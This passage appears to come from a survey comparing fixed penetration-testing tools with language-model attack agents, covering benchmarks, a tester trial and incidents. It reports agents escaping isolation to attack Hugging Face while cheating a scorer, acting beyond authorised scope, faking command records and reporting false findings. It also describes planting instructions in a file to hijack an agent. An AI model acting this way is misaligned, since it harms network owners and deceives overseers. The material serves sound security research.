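Because Caldera's actions are fixed, a security team can run an attack, change a detection rule and run exactly the same attack again. The central server records what each action did and what it returned, which helps the team write reports and restore the network. *AI-based Attacker Models for Enhancing Multi-Stage Cyberattack Simulations in Smart Grids* (2024) also describes cleanup commands that remove traces of an attack afterwards. NotPetya was not designed to be undone, so Maersk had to reinstall tens of thousands of computers.

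*Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) reports that Caldera's developers left out most techniques for breaking into a network, to prevent misuse. The researchers manually carried out the attack steps that Caldera did not cover.

Prewritten steps break easily, which is their main disadvantage. A command that works on one machine can fail on another because the Windows version or a security setting is different, and one early failure can make all later steps impossible. A chain of ten independent steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds about 35% of the time. A worm can fail on most machines and still spread, but an emulation exercise usually has only one network to work with.

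A failed step is also easy to misread, because a command that doesn't suit the machine can look much like an attack that the defences blocked. *LMDG* (2025), a data set of simulated attacks built using Caldera, includes seven attempts at lateral movement on recent versions of Windows, four of which failed. Its creators cite the newer versions' security features as a likely reason. That would be good news for defenders, but if the commands just didn't suit the machines, slightly different ones might have worked.

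These tools are still in use in 2026, and researchers continue to build on them. *Bounty Hunter* reports more than 1,700 actions in Caldera's library and describes Caldera as the most suitable platform for practical use, mainly because others can add their own planners. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), language models take over turning threat reports into an ordered sequence of Caldera actions. Caldera runs the actions, and another component sorts failures into known types and applies a repair for each type. That component matches error messages against fixed text patterns, so it could still have trouble with an unfamiliar message, as a parser does with an unlabelled password.

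## Language-model agents measured against the older tools, 2023 to 2026

A language model can often recognise a password from the text around it, even if nobody has written a parser for that kind of file. Since 2023 researchers have built agents in which a model operates scanners and exploit frameworks, interprets the results and decides what to attack next. Their reported success rates range from 3% to more than 90%, depending on the targets, the model and the harness. Researchers seldom ran a conventional tool on the same targets, so it is often unclear how much the model added.

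### How an agent carries out an attack

The harness gives the model a goal, a set of targets and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to scan a machine. The harness runs the command on a computer that can reach the targets and adds the output to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next reply. The model then replies with another action, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

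Language-model agents mostly use the same tools as human testers. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a network scanner, a program that identifies web software, and Metasploit. Many agents can also write their own code or use an ordinary login program, so nobody has to list all their possible actions in advance.

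The context is the agent's main memory, and it fills quickly. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which 108 commands filled the context with 54,000 tokens, or fragments of words. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. An agent can easily overlook a password in that much output, and some harnesses delete old output to save space.

### PentestGPT and its successors

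Two systems from the summer of 2023 shaped the later work. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, found that all the other papers in their review cited both. The first, which Happe helped build, had a model try to gain higher privileges on a single Linux machine without human help. The second, PentestGPT, used a model with a person's help to attack practice machines from hacking competitions.

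PentestGPT divided the work among three modules, which planned the attack, wrote commands and condensed the output. The planning module kept a text tree of finished and remaining tasks to keep track of the whole test. A person typed in the commands and reported the results. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) notes that the models still had trouble keeping track of the whole test.

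Later systems ran the commands themselves, and several divided the work among multiple agents. Research grew quickly, from 2 papers in 2023 to 37 in 2025, with another 29 in the first half of 2026, according to a count by He and colleagues.

### The six decisions compared

Agents and older tools make the six decisions from the first section in different ways.

| Decision | Older tools | Language-model agent | How the agent can go wrong |
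|---|---|---|---|
| Which action fits the target | Match flaw identifiers, ports or preconditions | Infers it from the output and general knowledge | Attacks services that have no flaw |
| In what order to act | Follow a fixed order, a shortest path or a calculated score | Decides after each result, usually without calculating | Stays on a hopeless path, or keeps switching |
| How to read the output | Look for text in an expected format | Reads unfamiliar text directly | Misses a clue or misreads an error |
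| What to remember | Store facts in a database | Relies on its context, unless the harness stores facts | Forgets a credential or links it to the wrong machine |
| Whether a step worked | Check for an open session or a known response | Interprets the response | Reports a success that did not happen |
| When to stop | Stop at the goal or when no actions remain | Declares itself finished | Stops too early, or repeats itself until time runs out |

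Agents are mainly better than the older tools at reading output and at thinking of actions that nobody has listed. The older tools keep more reliable records and have firmer tests of success. Agents also sometimes miss what an experienced tester would notice. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report that the models they tested often missed hints such as a web address containing "/node/" and a number, which suggests to a human tester that the site runs on Drupal, a common publishing system.

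### Reading the script on W

On the example network, an agent could begin much as db_autopwn does, by scanning W and launching the exploit that fits. The new step comes next, when the agent opens the script on W and finds a line with a server address, an account name and a third string, all unlabelled. Because models have processed many scripts in training, the agent can infer from the string's position that it is a password and from the address that it belongs to F, and it then needs only one login.

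The agent takes the local administrator's credential from F. If it tries this credential on A, as an experienced tester would, it can take the network administrator's credentials and log in to D.

Caldera could have completed the same chain with a suitable parser. The model's main contribution on this network is therefore its ability to interpret one line of text without a parser.

The agent could still fail if its harness keeps only the five most recent exchanges. Suppose it reads the script containing the password, then tries six exploits on F before it considers logging in. All six fail because F is fully patched, and by then the password is no longer in the context. Unless the agent rereads the script, it ends with only W, the same result as db_autopwn.

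### Tests against single machines

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues published a test of 19 models on 300 servers. They chose 30 publicly known flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, and built ten servers for each flaw. Five of the ten had one additional service without known flaws, and the other five had three such services. The agent received only the server's address and had to get a shell, a connection through which it could run commands.

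The models succeeded on 10.7% to 69.3% of the servers. More capable models generally did better, and when the strongest ones failed, the usual cause was missing or badly used tools rather than poor reasoning. Luo and colleagues designed the test partly because earlier benchmarks had specified which service to attack or even how to attack it. But the test counted a first shell as success, so on the example network it would cover only the break-in to W.

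The 2025 benchmark PentestEval, which tested older models, found less favourable results. Yang and colleagues had experts solve 12 vulnerable web scenarios by hand, then compared nine models' answers with the experts' at each stage. Success rates were below 50% at most stages and lowest, at about 25% each, for choosing the next attack and writing the exploit.

The best-known result from PentestEval is a 31% success rate for complete attacks. The abstract attributes this to "end-to-end pipelines", but the introduction attributes it to an automated version of PentestGPT. PentestGPT reached 39% when a person carried out the commands. VulnBot and PentestAgent, two systems designed to work without a person, reached 6% and 3%. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, so the 31% applies to one particular system, using models that were already old when the paper appeared in December 2025.

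### CheckMate and the return of planning

Wang and colleagues first compared existing agents on 120 randomly chosen applications from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, performed best when running the model Sonnet 4.5, beating four systems built for penetration testing. When the researchers replaced either the coding agent or the model, the new combination could not pinpoint an exploitable flaw on any target.

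Claude Code was nevertheless erratic. It would download an exploit and then abandon it to write another for a different target. It scanned all ports in one session and only the most common ones in the next. The researchers therefore built CheckMate, which leaves the plan to a classical planner and gives the model narrower jobs. CheckMate repeats four steps:

1. The planner finds every action it can reach from the known facts and works out the first step towards each.
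2. The model selects one of these first steps.
3. An agent carries it out, using a prepared instruction that names the tool.
4. A program or a model turns the output into new facts for the planner.

The fourth step removes a major obstacle to classical planning, which normally requires every action's effects to be specified in advance. CheckMate can mark an effect as unknown until the action has run. On the example network, a model would read the script on W and record that the password in it opens F. The planner would then keep the login to F on its list of possible actions, however many other attempts came first.

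CheckMate obtained a shell on 88% of the targets. Its success rate was more than 20% higher than Claude Code's. On 20 tasks that both could solve, it took an average of 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68, less than half the time and money Claude Code needed. It was also more consistent across repeated runs. When the researchers ran each task three times, Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of the tasks.

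This is good evidence that planning helps an agent choose and complete an attack on one application. It is weaker evidence about chaining credentials, because most Vulhub targets have no second machine to move to. CheckMate also had prepared actions for specialised tools, so the planner may not explain all of the improvement.

### Incalmo and its baseline

Incalmo was built for networks of many machines. Singer and colleagues tested it on 40 virtual networks of 22 to 50 machines, whose weaknesses included known software flaws and passwords stored in readable files. The goal was to copy sensitive data from ten of the networks and to gain full control of important machines on the other 30. Each system had five attempts per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

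The comparison system, ExpertPromptShell, was a language model that typed commands directly, with instructions the researchers had written with a security expert at an AI company. They chose it because it had outperformed the other language-model systems, including PentestGPT, in a preliminary test on ten of the networks. ExpertPromptShell and Incalmo both used the model Sonnet 4.

| Result over five attempts | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
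|---|---|---|
| Networks where it reached at least one target | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Networks where it reached a target every time | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Networks where it reached at least half the targets | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Networks where it reached all the targets | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The first row uses a lenient measure, since a system that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success in five. But the second row shows that Incalmo was usually consistent, so the measure does not explain the large difference between the two systems.

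Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of ExpertPromptShell's tasks were irrelevant, such as futile attempts to guess passwords. It also wrote faulty exploits, and it often reused an exploit to send each new command instead of establishing a stable connection.

Incalmo avoids these mistakes by limiting the model to five general tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search for information and copy data out. The model writes short programs that combine these tasks, and ordinary software carries out the tasks with scanners, Metasploit exploits and code from Caldera. Incalmo also records each machine and credential and uses an attack graph to suggest routes.

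One of the test networks imitated the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax. Incalmo first took over a web server that gave it no further access. It then took over a second, found readable passwords there, used them to enter the database servers and copied the data out through a web server. The sequence resembles the path through the example network, with one exploit followed by a series of logins.

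### What the parts of Incalmo contributed

Singer and colleagues tested which parts of Incalmo mattered by removing them and running the system on ten of the networks. Without the general tasks, it failed on all ten networks with each of the ten models tested. Without direct access to the stored facts and attack graph, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Changing the model made less difference. The complete system reached targets on six to nine networks with every model, including small, cheap ones.

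In a separate test, the researchers had a model carry out the tasks instead of conventional software, and the system failed on all three networks. Much of Incalmo's success therefore came from that software carrying out the model's plans reliably.

This design also gives up the ability that would help most on W, which is the model's ability to recognise an unlabelled password. In Incalmo, a fixed program searches common folders for credentials, and parsers turn what it finds into facts. The model receives the results of this search, so it may never read an unlabelled password. An ordinary agent might understand the password and then lose track of it. Incalmo would keep track of it, but only if the search and parsers had recorded it, which they might not.

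Incalmo's three failures all occurred because the model did not repeat its scan from inside the network, which can reveal machines that a scan from outside cannot. In some other attacks, it stopped after reaching one target, although the attack graph showed more.

### The same attack 400 times

Most studies run each model only a few times. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same machine. The machine had a web shop with an SQL injection flaw, a remote login with an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone read a list of credentials. The harness allowed 25 steps and intervened if a model repeated itself.

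| Model | Runs in which it exploited all three services | Most common reason for failure | Runs in which it tried a found credential on the remote login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | None stood out | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Anthropic's servers were overloaded (39 runs) | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | It used up its 25 steps (23 runs) | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | It declared itself finished too early (52 runs) | 57 |

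Claude's figure is a misleading measure of its ability because overloaded servers caused all its failures, though such failures still affect how reliable a model is in practice. In an earlier draft of the paper, these server errors were wrongly described as refusals to attack.

In the last column, the weaker models appear better at reusing credentials, but the test was not designed to measure this. Qwen kept its full history, while the other three models kept only about five exchanges. This difference cannot fully explain the result, because GPT-4o-mini was one of those three.

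The order of attack may also have mattered. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually attacked the file server first, so they could have found the credentials before they tried the remote login. Claude and Gemini started with the web shop. The harness's instructions listed the remote login before the file server, and a model that followed that order would have had little reason to try the credentials on the remote login, which it would already have entered. Erdem concludes that a fair comparison would need equal histories.

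### How small errors break a long chain

An agent that usually completes each step can still fail at most attacks. If an attack has seven independent steps and the agent succeeds at each 85% of the time, it completes all seven with probability

*0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32*

or about 32%. At 95% per step, the result would be 70%. One extra attempt at each step also helps a great deal if the second attempt is independent of the first. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775, and the whole chain with probability 0.9775⁷, or about 85%.

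Failures in a real attack are often correlated. An agent that records a password under the wrong account will fail however often it tries to log in, and so will later steps that need the same login. Better memory can therefore improve a long attack more than extra attempts do.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed attacks by five systems. In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, misread the output or got a command wrong. The other 58% were failures of planning and memory. In 18% of all failures, the agent forgot something, typically a credential from an earlier stage. In another 16%, it committed too early to one line of attack.

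Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found the same weakness more widely. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* that agents lost track of credentials, open sessions and routes as they moved between stages. The researchers traced most failures of lateral movement to outdated information, such as a credential that no longer worked. Agents also accepted plausible output as proof of success and passed their mistakes on to other agents.

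The reviewers want agents to record where each credential came from, who owns it, which machine they may try it on and when it expires. The reviewers also advise against letting the same model carry out an action and judge whether it worked. The older frameworks already separated these jobs to some extent. Metasploit, for example, registers a session only if one has opened.

### Attack graphs as memory

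Several newer systems store what an agent learns in a graph outside the model's context. MulVAL needed a description of the network before analysis began, whereas an agent's graph can start almost empty and grow as the agent discovers machines and credentials. Incalmo, for example, uses its graph to recalculate possible routes from the latest facts. It does this with a simple exhaustive search, which Singer and colleagues found fast enough for networks of hundreds of machines.

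*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Intentest, a system that uses a graph to keep the agent's plans tied to evidence. Each node is a verified fact, and each edge is an intention based on earlier facts. On the example network, "this password opens F" would be a fact, and "log in to F" would be an intention that follows from it. The agent can return to this intention after an hour on other tasks without searching through all the output since then.

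Intentest outperformed VulnBot, the strongest system it was compared with, by about 44 percentage points in the share of web challenges solved. Adding a component that suggests the next intention from past attacks reduced the average number of rounds by about a third on successful medium tasks and nearly half on successful hard ones, but the agent did not solve any additional tasks.

Intentest treats facts as permanent once the agent has verified them, which brings back the monotonicity assumption of the early attack graphs. This suits web challenges that stay the same. On an office network, the administrator may log out of A or change a password, leaving the record with the kind of outdated credential that the 111-study review warns about. An expiry date or a fresh check before each use would reduce the problem.

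An agent with a graph still needs a way to decide when to give up on a route. PentestGPT v2, by Deng and colleagues, estimates how many steps a route still needs, how strong the evidence for it is, how full the context is and how often similar attempts have worked. It abandons routes that look too difficult. With these estimates, the rate of planning and memory failures fell from 58% to 27%.

### Newer models and simpler harnesses

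Improvements in the models have made some of this engineering less important. Deng and colleagues ran five older systems on 104 web challenges. The systems solved between 27% and 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with the newer GPT-5, so the worst system with GPT-5 did slightly better than the best with GPT-4o.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 specialised systems with two general coding agents given only simple instructions. The coding agents scored 72 and 69 points, more than most of the specialised systems. One system's score rose from 83 to 90 after the researchers removed its knowledge base, which had sometimes supplied advice for the wrong software.

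In this test, only one in six attempts at a challenge that required combining several flaws completed the chain. Eight of the 13 specialised systems reported at least one false "flag", the secret text that proves success, and switching the model to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. An independent check would catch a false flag in a competition, but a real network has no flag to check.

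Results on the practice network Game of Active Directory (GOAD) show how quickly the field has moved. GOAD has five Windows servers in three domains (groups of machines and accounts managed together). Attackers have to find and reuse credentials to take over the whole network.

| System | Model | Best or typical result on GOAD |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of Cochise | GPT-4o | 1 of 5 servers |
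| Earlier version of Cochise | GPT-5 | 2 of 5 servers |
| PentestGPT v2 | Models from late 2025 | 4 of 5 servers |
| Cochise, 2026 version | Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7 | All three domains in 3 of 5 runs with each model |

The first three results come from Deng and colleagues, who counted the best of three attempts. The last comes from *Cochise* (2026), for which Happe and Cito built a deliberately simple system of 630 lines of code. One part plans and keeps a list of tasks and compromised accounts. It gives each task to a fresh agent, which reports back and is then discarded along with its context. The system starts on a machine inside the network, so it does not have to break in from the internet.

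Five runs are too few for a precise success rate, since three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But both models took over at least one domain in every run, and Happe and Cito concluded that targets like GOAD leave little room to measure further progress. Gemini 3 Flash cost an average of $1.75 an hour and Opus 4.7 cost $21.35, although Opus compromised more than twice as many accounts per hour.

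*AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes harder networks, some with active defences and honeypots (decoy machines that alert defenders to an intruder). Six leading AI systems had to gain access, increase their privileges and spread to other machines, and completed a significant share of the tasks. *Big Enough to Break Out* reports a similar trend, from an older agent that needs only freely available models and ordinary graphics processors to a newer one that uses Claude. The failures in the older studies therefore don't show the limit of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

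### The missing comparison with older tools

Happe and Cito reviewed 18 sets of test targets up to May 2025 and urged researchers to create baselines. In all but two of the papers in their review, researchers had attacked only single machines. Later studies include more networks but still mostly compare language-model systems with one another.

Wang and colleagues say they left traditional tools out of the CheckMate tests because these tools "neither offer reproducible implementations nor have automation capabilities". That is true of some planning research, but the claim is too broad. Metasploit and Caldera are free, and both can run unattended. A script that scanned each Vulhub target and ran the matching Metasploit modules would have been a simple control.

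The same control would suit the 300-server test, since all 30 flaws were publicly known and the agents had Metasploit. If such a script had taken over half the servers, a model's 69% would look like a moderate improvement, whereas a script result of 5% would mean that most of the takeovers depended on the model. The 400-run study needs a control even more, because its prompt listed standard tools for each of the three services. A short script could have run them in the same order every time, probably with fewer failures than any of the models.

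Singer and colleagues tested a conventional tool, Caldera, on ten of their networks with several strategies. It reached no targets and often attacked the machine it had started from. A popular older tool therefore could not do what Incalmo did, but the comparison was unequal because Caldera's developers left out most techniques for breaking in from outside, whereas Incalmo had exploits for the flaws it met. A tool like HARMer, which combines an attack graph with Metasploit, would have been a stronger comparison at this first step, although it would have had trouble with the stored passwords.

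The test conditions may also overstate the agents' ability. Incalmo faced no defenders, so it had no need to avoid detection. He and colleagues report that in a 2025 benchmark, all the agents scored zero on tasks protected by a web application firewall. They also describe a 2026 study that found 71 cases in which agents seemed to have memorised a challenge. Success fell by 29% after the researchers removed the effect of memorisation. Older tools can have a similar advantage if a test uses flaws for which they already have exploits, but researchers can check a tool's list of exploits much more easily than they can find out what a model has memorised.

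A better test would give both kinds of system the same starting position, exploits and time, on a new network with working defences. It would count locked accounts and crashed services as well as captured machines. For Incalmo, the most informative experiment would replace the language model with Caldera's planner and keep all the software for scanning, exploitation and lateral movement. Since both planners could carry out the same actions, the difference in results would show how much the model's choices contribute.

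## Language-model agents in professional use and in real intrusions

Many penetration testers had begun to use agents at work while researchers were still testing them on practice networks. In a survey published in November 2026 in *Beyond Automation*, 159 of 167 respondents (95.2%) had used language-model tools for penetration testing in the previous 12 months. Of these users, 54.1% relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code, and 21.4% on agents built for penetration testing. Another 15.7% had built their own agent workflows, and 8.8% mainly used a chat window.

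The researchers recruited respondents through public security communities and asked people to share the survey, so people already interested in the tools may have been more likely to answer. All respondents had tested systems themselves, for a median of three years, but only 103 worked in security jobs. About 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China. The figures therefore show that agents are common in one community of testers, but they may not hold for the profession worldwide.

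Respondents used models for far more than they trusted them to do alone.

| Task | Use a model in more than a quarter of cases | Think a model can do it alone or with limited checking |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing flaws and choosing what to attack | 92.9% | 44.2% |
| Going further after a break-in, for instance with stolen credentials | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Confirming that a flaw is real and what harm it could do | 79.5% | 36.8% |

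Three-quarters of the users substantially checked a model's suggestions before acting on them. The users' most common complaint, from 39.6%, was that models handled complex networks poorly, where a model has to keep track of credentials, sessions and routes. Agents had the same weakness in the laboratory.

Sixty users mainly gave the model a goal, a scope and some limits, then let it choose and carry out the steps, but 46 of them still had to intervene. The group's most common complaint (43.3%) was that the model strayed beyond the scope or the safety limits. Only one of the 18 people who used models for help with small tasks reported this. One tester explained that an agent may lose its limits when the harness compresses a long context. Even if models could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep a person involved.

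### A trial with and without a model

The same researchers gave 40 testers eight hours each to attack identical copies of a network. They paired the testers by experience and let one randomly chosen member of each pair use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also had the agent attack the network once by itself.

| | Testers with the agent | Testers without it | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
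| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Runs with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Runs with actions outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The agent alone had more findings than the average tester in either group, but its findings were all on the outer network, where it kept working on one website. A tester whose agent got stuck on the same site told it to try another, which led into the internal network. One run with one model is weak evidence about what agents can't do alone, but it shows that the number of findings can be a poor measure of how far an attack got.

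The testers with the agent also tended to find the same things. Of the 13 who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two testers without the agent got in through a gateway, which the only agent to try it failed to get through. The unassisted group made 16 findings that the other group missed, 11 of them serious, and one of its members had the highest score. A company that has the same model test its network every month may therefore keep missing the same weaknesses.

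### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, describes an attack that an autonomous agent system drove "end to end". The company's investigators analysed a log of more than 17,000 events.

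The agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They could already produce the secret text that proved success, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

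No person chose Hugging Face as the target or directed the attack. One agent coordinated much of the cheating by giving others assignments, and some of those agents passed work on to others. People had chances to intervene earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June, and the staff on call advised against stopping the run.

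One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The agents combined exposed credentials with flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems, obtained more powerful credentials inside, and used those to get further into the systems. They copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of servers.

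A secret scanner with the right pattern could have found the 14 credentials, and a short script could have tested them. A script could also have repeated the break-in once somebody knew the method. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, notes that hundreds of agents were using one agent's technique within hours. But nobody could have written a script for the break-in beforehand, because the method depended on flaws that the agents discovered along the way.

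The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. The investigators studied how the agents in the transcripts behaved but not how much those agents compromised, so the evidence on the damage comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

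### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up created by four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency, claims that agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through other companies' software (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for flaws. According to the draft report it disclosed in October 2026, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

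Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of these systems, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s story, reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the other companies' products. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, not disclosing everything it had done and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the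 draft and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem that Anthropic could have managed better.

If Anthropic is right about the earlier attempts, "under 12 hours" covers only the successful part of a longer effort. It is also unclear how autonomous the agents were, including whether they or Cathedral's staff decided to switch to the other companies' software. Neither side has named the products or the flaws, or said whether the agents used stolen credentials. An exploit framework might have been enough if the flaws were already public, but a fixed script would have failed if the agents had to discover them.

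### Hostile use of Claude

Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. According to the trade publication The Stack, the hackers had Claude look for valuable databases and write exploit code to steal legitimate credentials. Anthropic said the hackers identified the most powerful accounts, created backdoors and copied out data "with minimal human supervision".

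BloodHound could already find powerful accounts on a Windows network, and Mimikatz could collect credentials from memory. A script that combined the two would have had more trouble identifying valuable databases at organisations that store data differently. This account comes from Anthropic, which could see what the hackers asked Claude to do but may not have seen everything that happened on the victims' networks.

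### Familiar attacks or a new capability

One interpretation of such cases is that agents make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC took this view in November 2026. The security company Elastic called the route into Hugging Face "familiar" and said its existing detection rules already covered that type of behaviour. Sophos, another security company, argued that the fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Both sell conventional defences, but the facts partly support them. The agents used credentials that people had left in public, and withdrawing those credentials would have closed one way in.

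The evidence that agents are persistent is especially strong, since hundreds of them worked for days on tasks that were often impossible. It is less certain that such attacks are cheap. Hugging Face thinks agents lower the cost of a long campaign, but METR used about $400,000 worth of model access just to investigate this one. Running 700 agents could be expensive for an attacker who had to pay for them.

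Elastic's argument is also mainly about detection. A rule that detects the use of stolen credentials works whether a person or a program stole them, but it doesn't show how the attacker found a way in. On that question, the Hugging Face case is good evidence that programs have a new ability to adapt to an unfamiliar target without a person. NotPetya spread faster, but only by methods its creators had built into it. OpenAI's agents started with no plan for attacking Hugging Face and developed one from what they found.

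Skilled people have always been able to do this, so the capability is new only for software. The other two cases are weaker evidence that software has it. In the 2025 campaign, people chose the targets and supervised at least some of the work. The Cathedral case could fit either interpretation because no one has yet explained who made the decisions.

The two interpretations are compatible, and OpenAI's report contains both. OpenAI calls the incident a "critical shift in the security landscape" but also writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Defenders still have to separate networks, limit what each account can do and protect credentials, but they can no longer assume that an automated attacker will need a person's help when it meets something unexpected.

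### Scope, damage and false reports

The same adaptability causes problems in authorised tests. db_autopwn attacked every machine in its database but could not add machines by itself, whereas an agent can. In the 40-person trial, one agent was testing two authorised parts of the network when it discovered a third, which was off limits, and tested that too. Another suggested an excluded network as a possible next step. When the tester selected it, the agent treated the choice as permission, even after identifying the network as outside the original scope. Four testers' runs accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, so a tester can't judge the risk from one run that stays in scope.

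Similar failures have affected real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during security evaluations, after a mistake in another company's test environment gave them internet access. According to Sophos, Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but the rate could be much higher among runs with a working internet connection, since many may not have had one. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports a fourth case.

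In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took several unauthorised actions. The models in the first three incidents and in this test ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task.

Agents can also do damage while staying in scope. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents made so many requests to an internal software service that it went down. Older tools crashed services too, but a tester can try a fixed script in a lab first and know which actions it will take on the customer's network. One survey respondent had slowed full automation because current models "can be very aggressive and are hard to control", especially where a business has to keep running.

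False claims add to reviewers' work. Reviewers in the trial rejected 25.5% of the findings from testers who had the agent and about 19% of those from testers who didn't. The assisted testers also submitted about three times as many findings, so reviewers had to weed out roughly 105 invalid ones from them, compared with 27 from the other group. One report described a suspected flaw in a password-reset page as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. Another named the wrong machine as the source of stolen credentials, which could have led the customer to fix that machine instead of the right one.

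The filters that prevent misuse can also block legitimate work. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters rejected its requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers.

T Y and Nath (2026) argue in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that such safeguards poorly suit testing agents. Developers designed them for conversations, in which a person supervises, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. A testing agent turns its output into actions and takes input from machines that someone else may control. On the example network, an intruder could leave a file on F with instructions to attack another company. An agent might follow those instructions, whereas a parser that looks only for passwords would ignore them.

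### Putting fixed code around the model

These problems have led researchers towards a hybrid in which the model chooses actions and ordinary code controls them. *Beyond Automation* recommends enforcing the scope in software, by checking each action against a list of authorised targets and sending network traffic through a gateway that blocks connections to anything else. Both measures are useful because an agent can write its own program, and the command that starts that program may not include the addresses it contacts.

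On the example network, the gateway would allow connections only to W, F, A and D. If the script on W also contained a key to another company's storage service, the agent could recognise the key but could not use it. The gateway would not prevent damage to the four authorised machines, so the harness would need other rules. For example, it could count failed logins and stop before an account locks, or ask a person before running an exploit that might crash a server.

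Fixed controls can also have flaws. OpenAI had restricted its agents' network access, but they escaped through the service meant to supply software packages safely. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose. It also found in a later test that the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about 7 of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the 14 credentials.

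The harness should also keep its records where the agent cannot change them. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. These were small experiments that were easy to spot, and the agents tried but failed to edit the original transcripts afterwards. Even accurate records can be hard to use. The 20 assisted testers in the trial left 2,250 files of evidence, and reviewers often had to combine several to check one finding. *Beyond Automation* therefore suggests that tools link each finding to the actions and output that support it.

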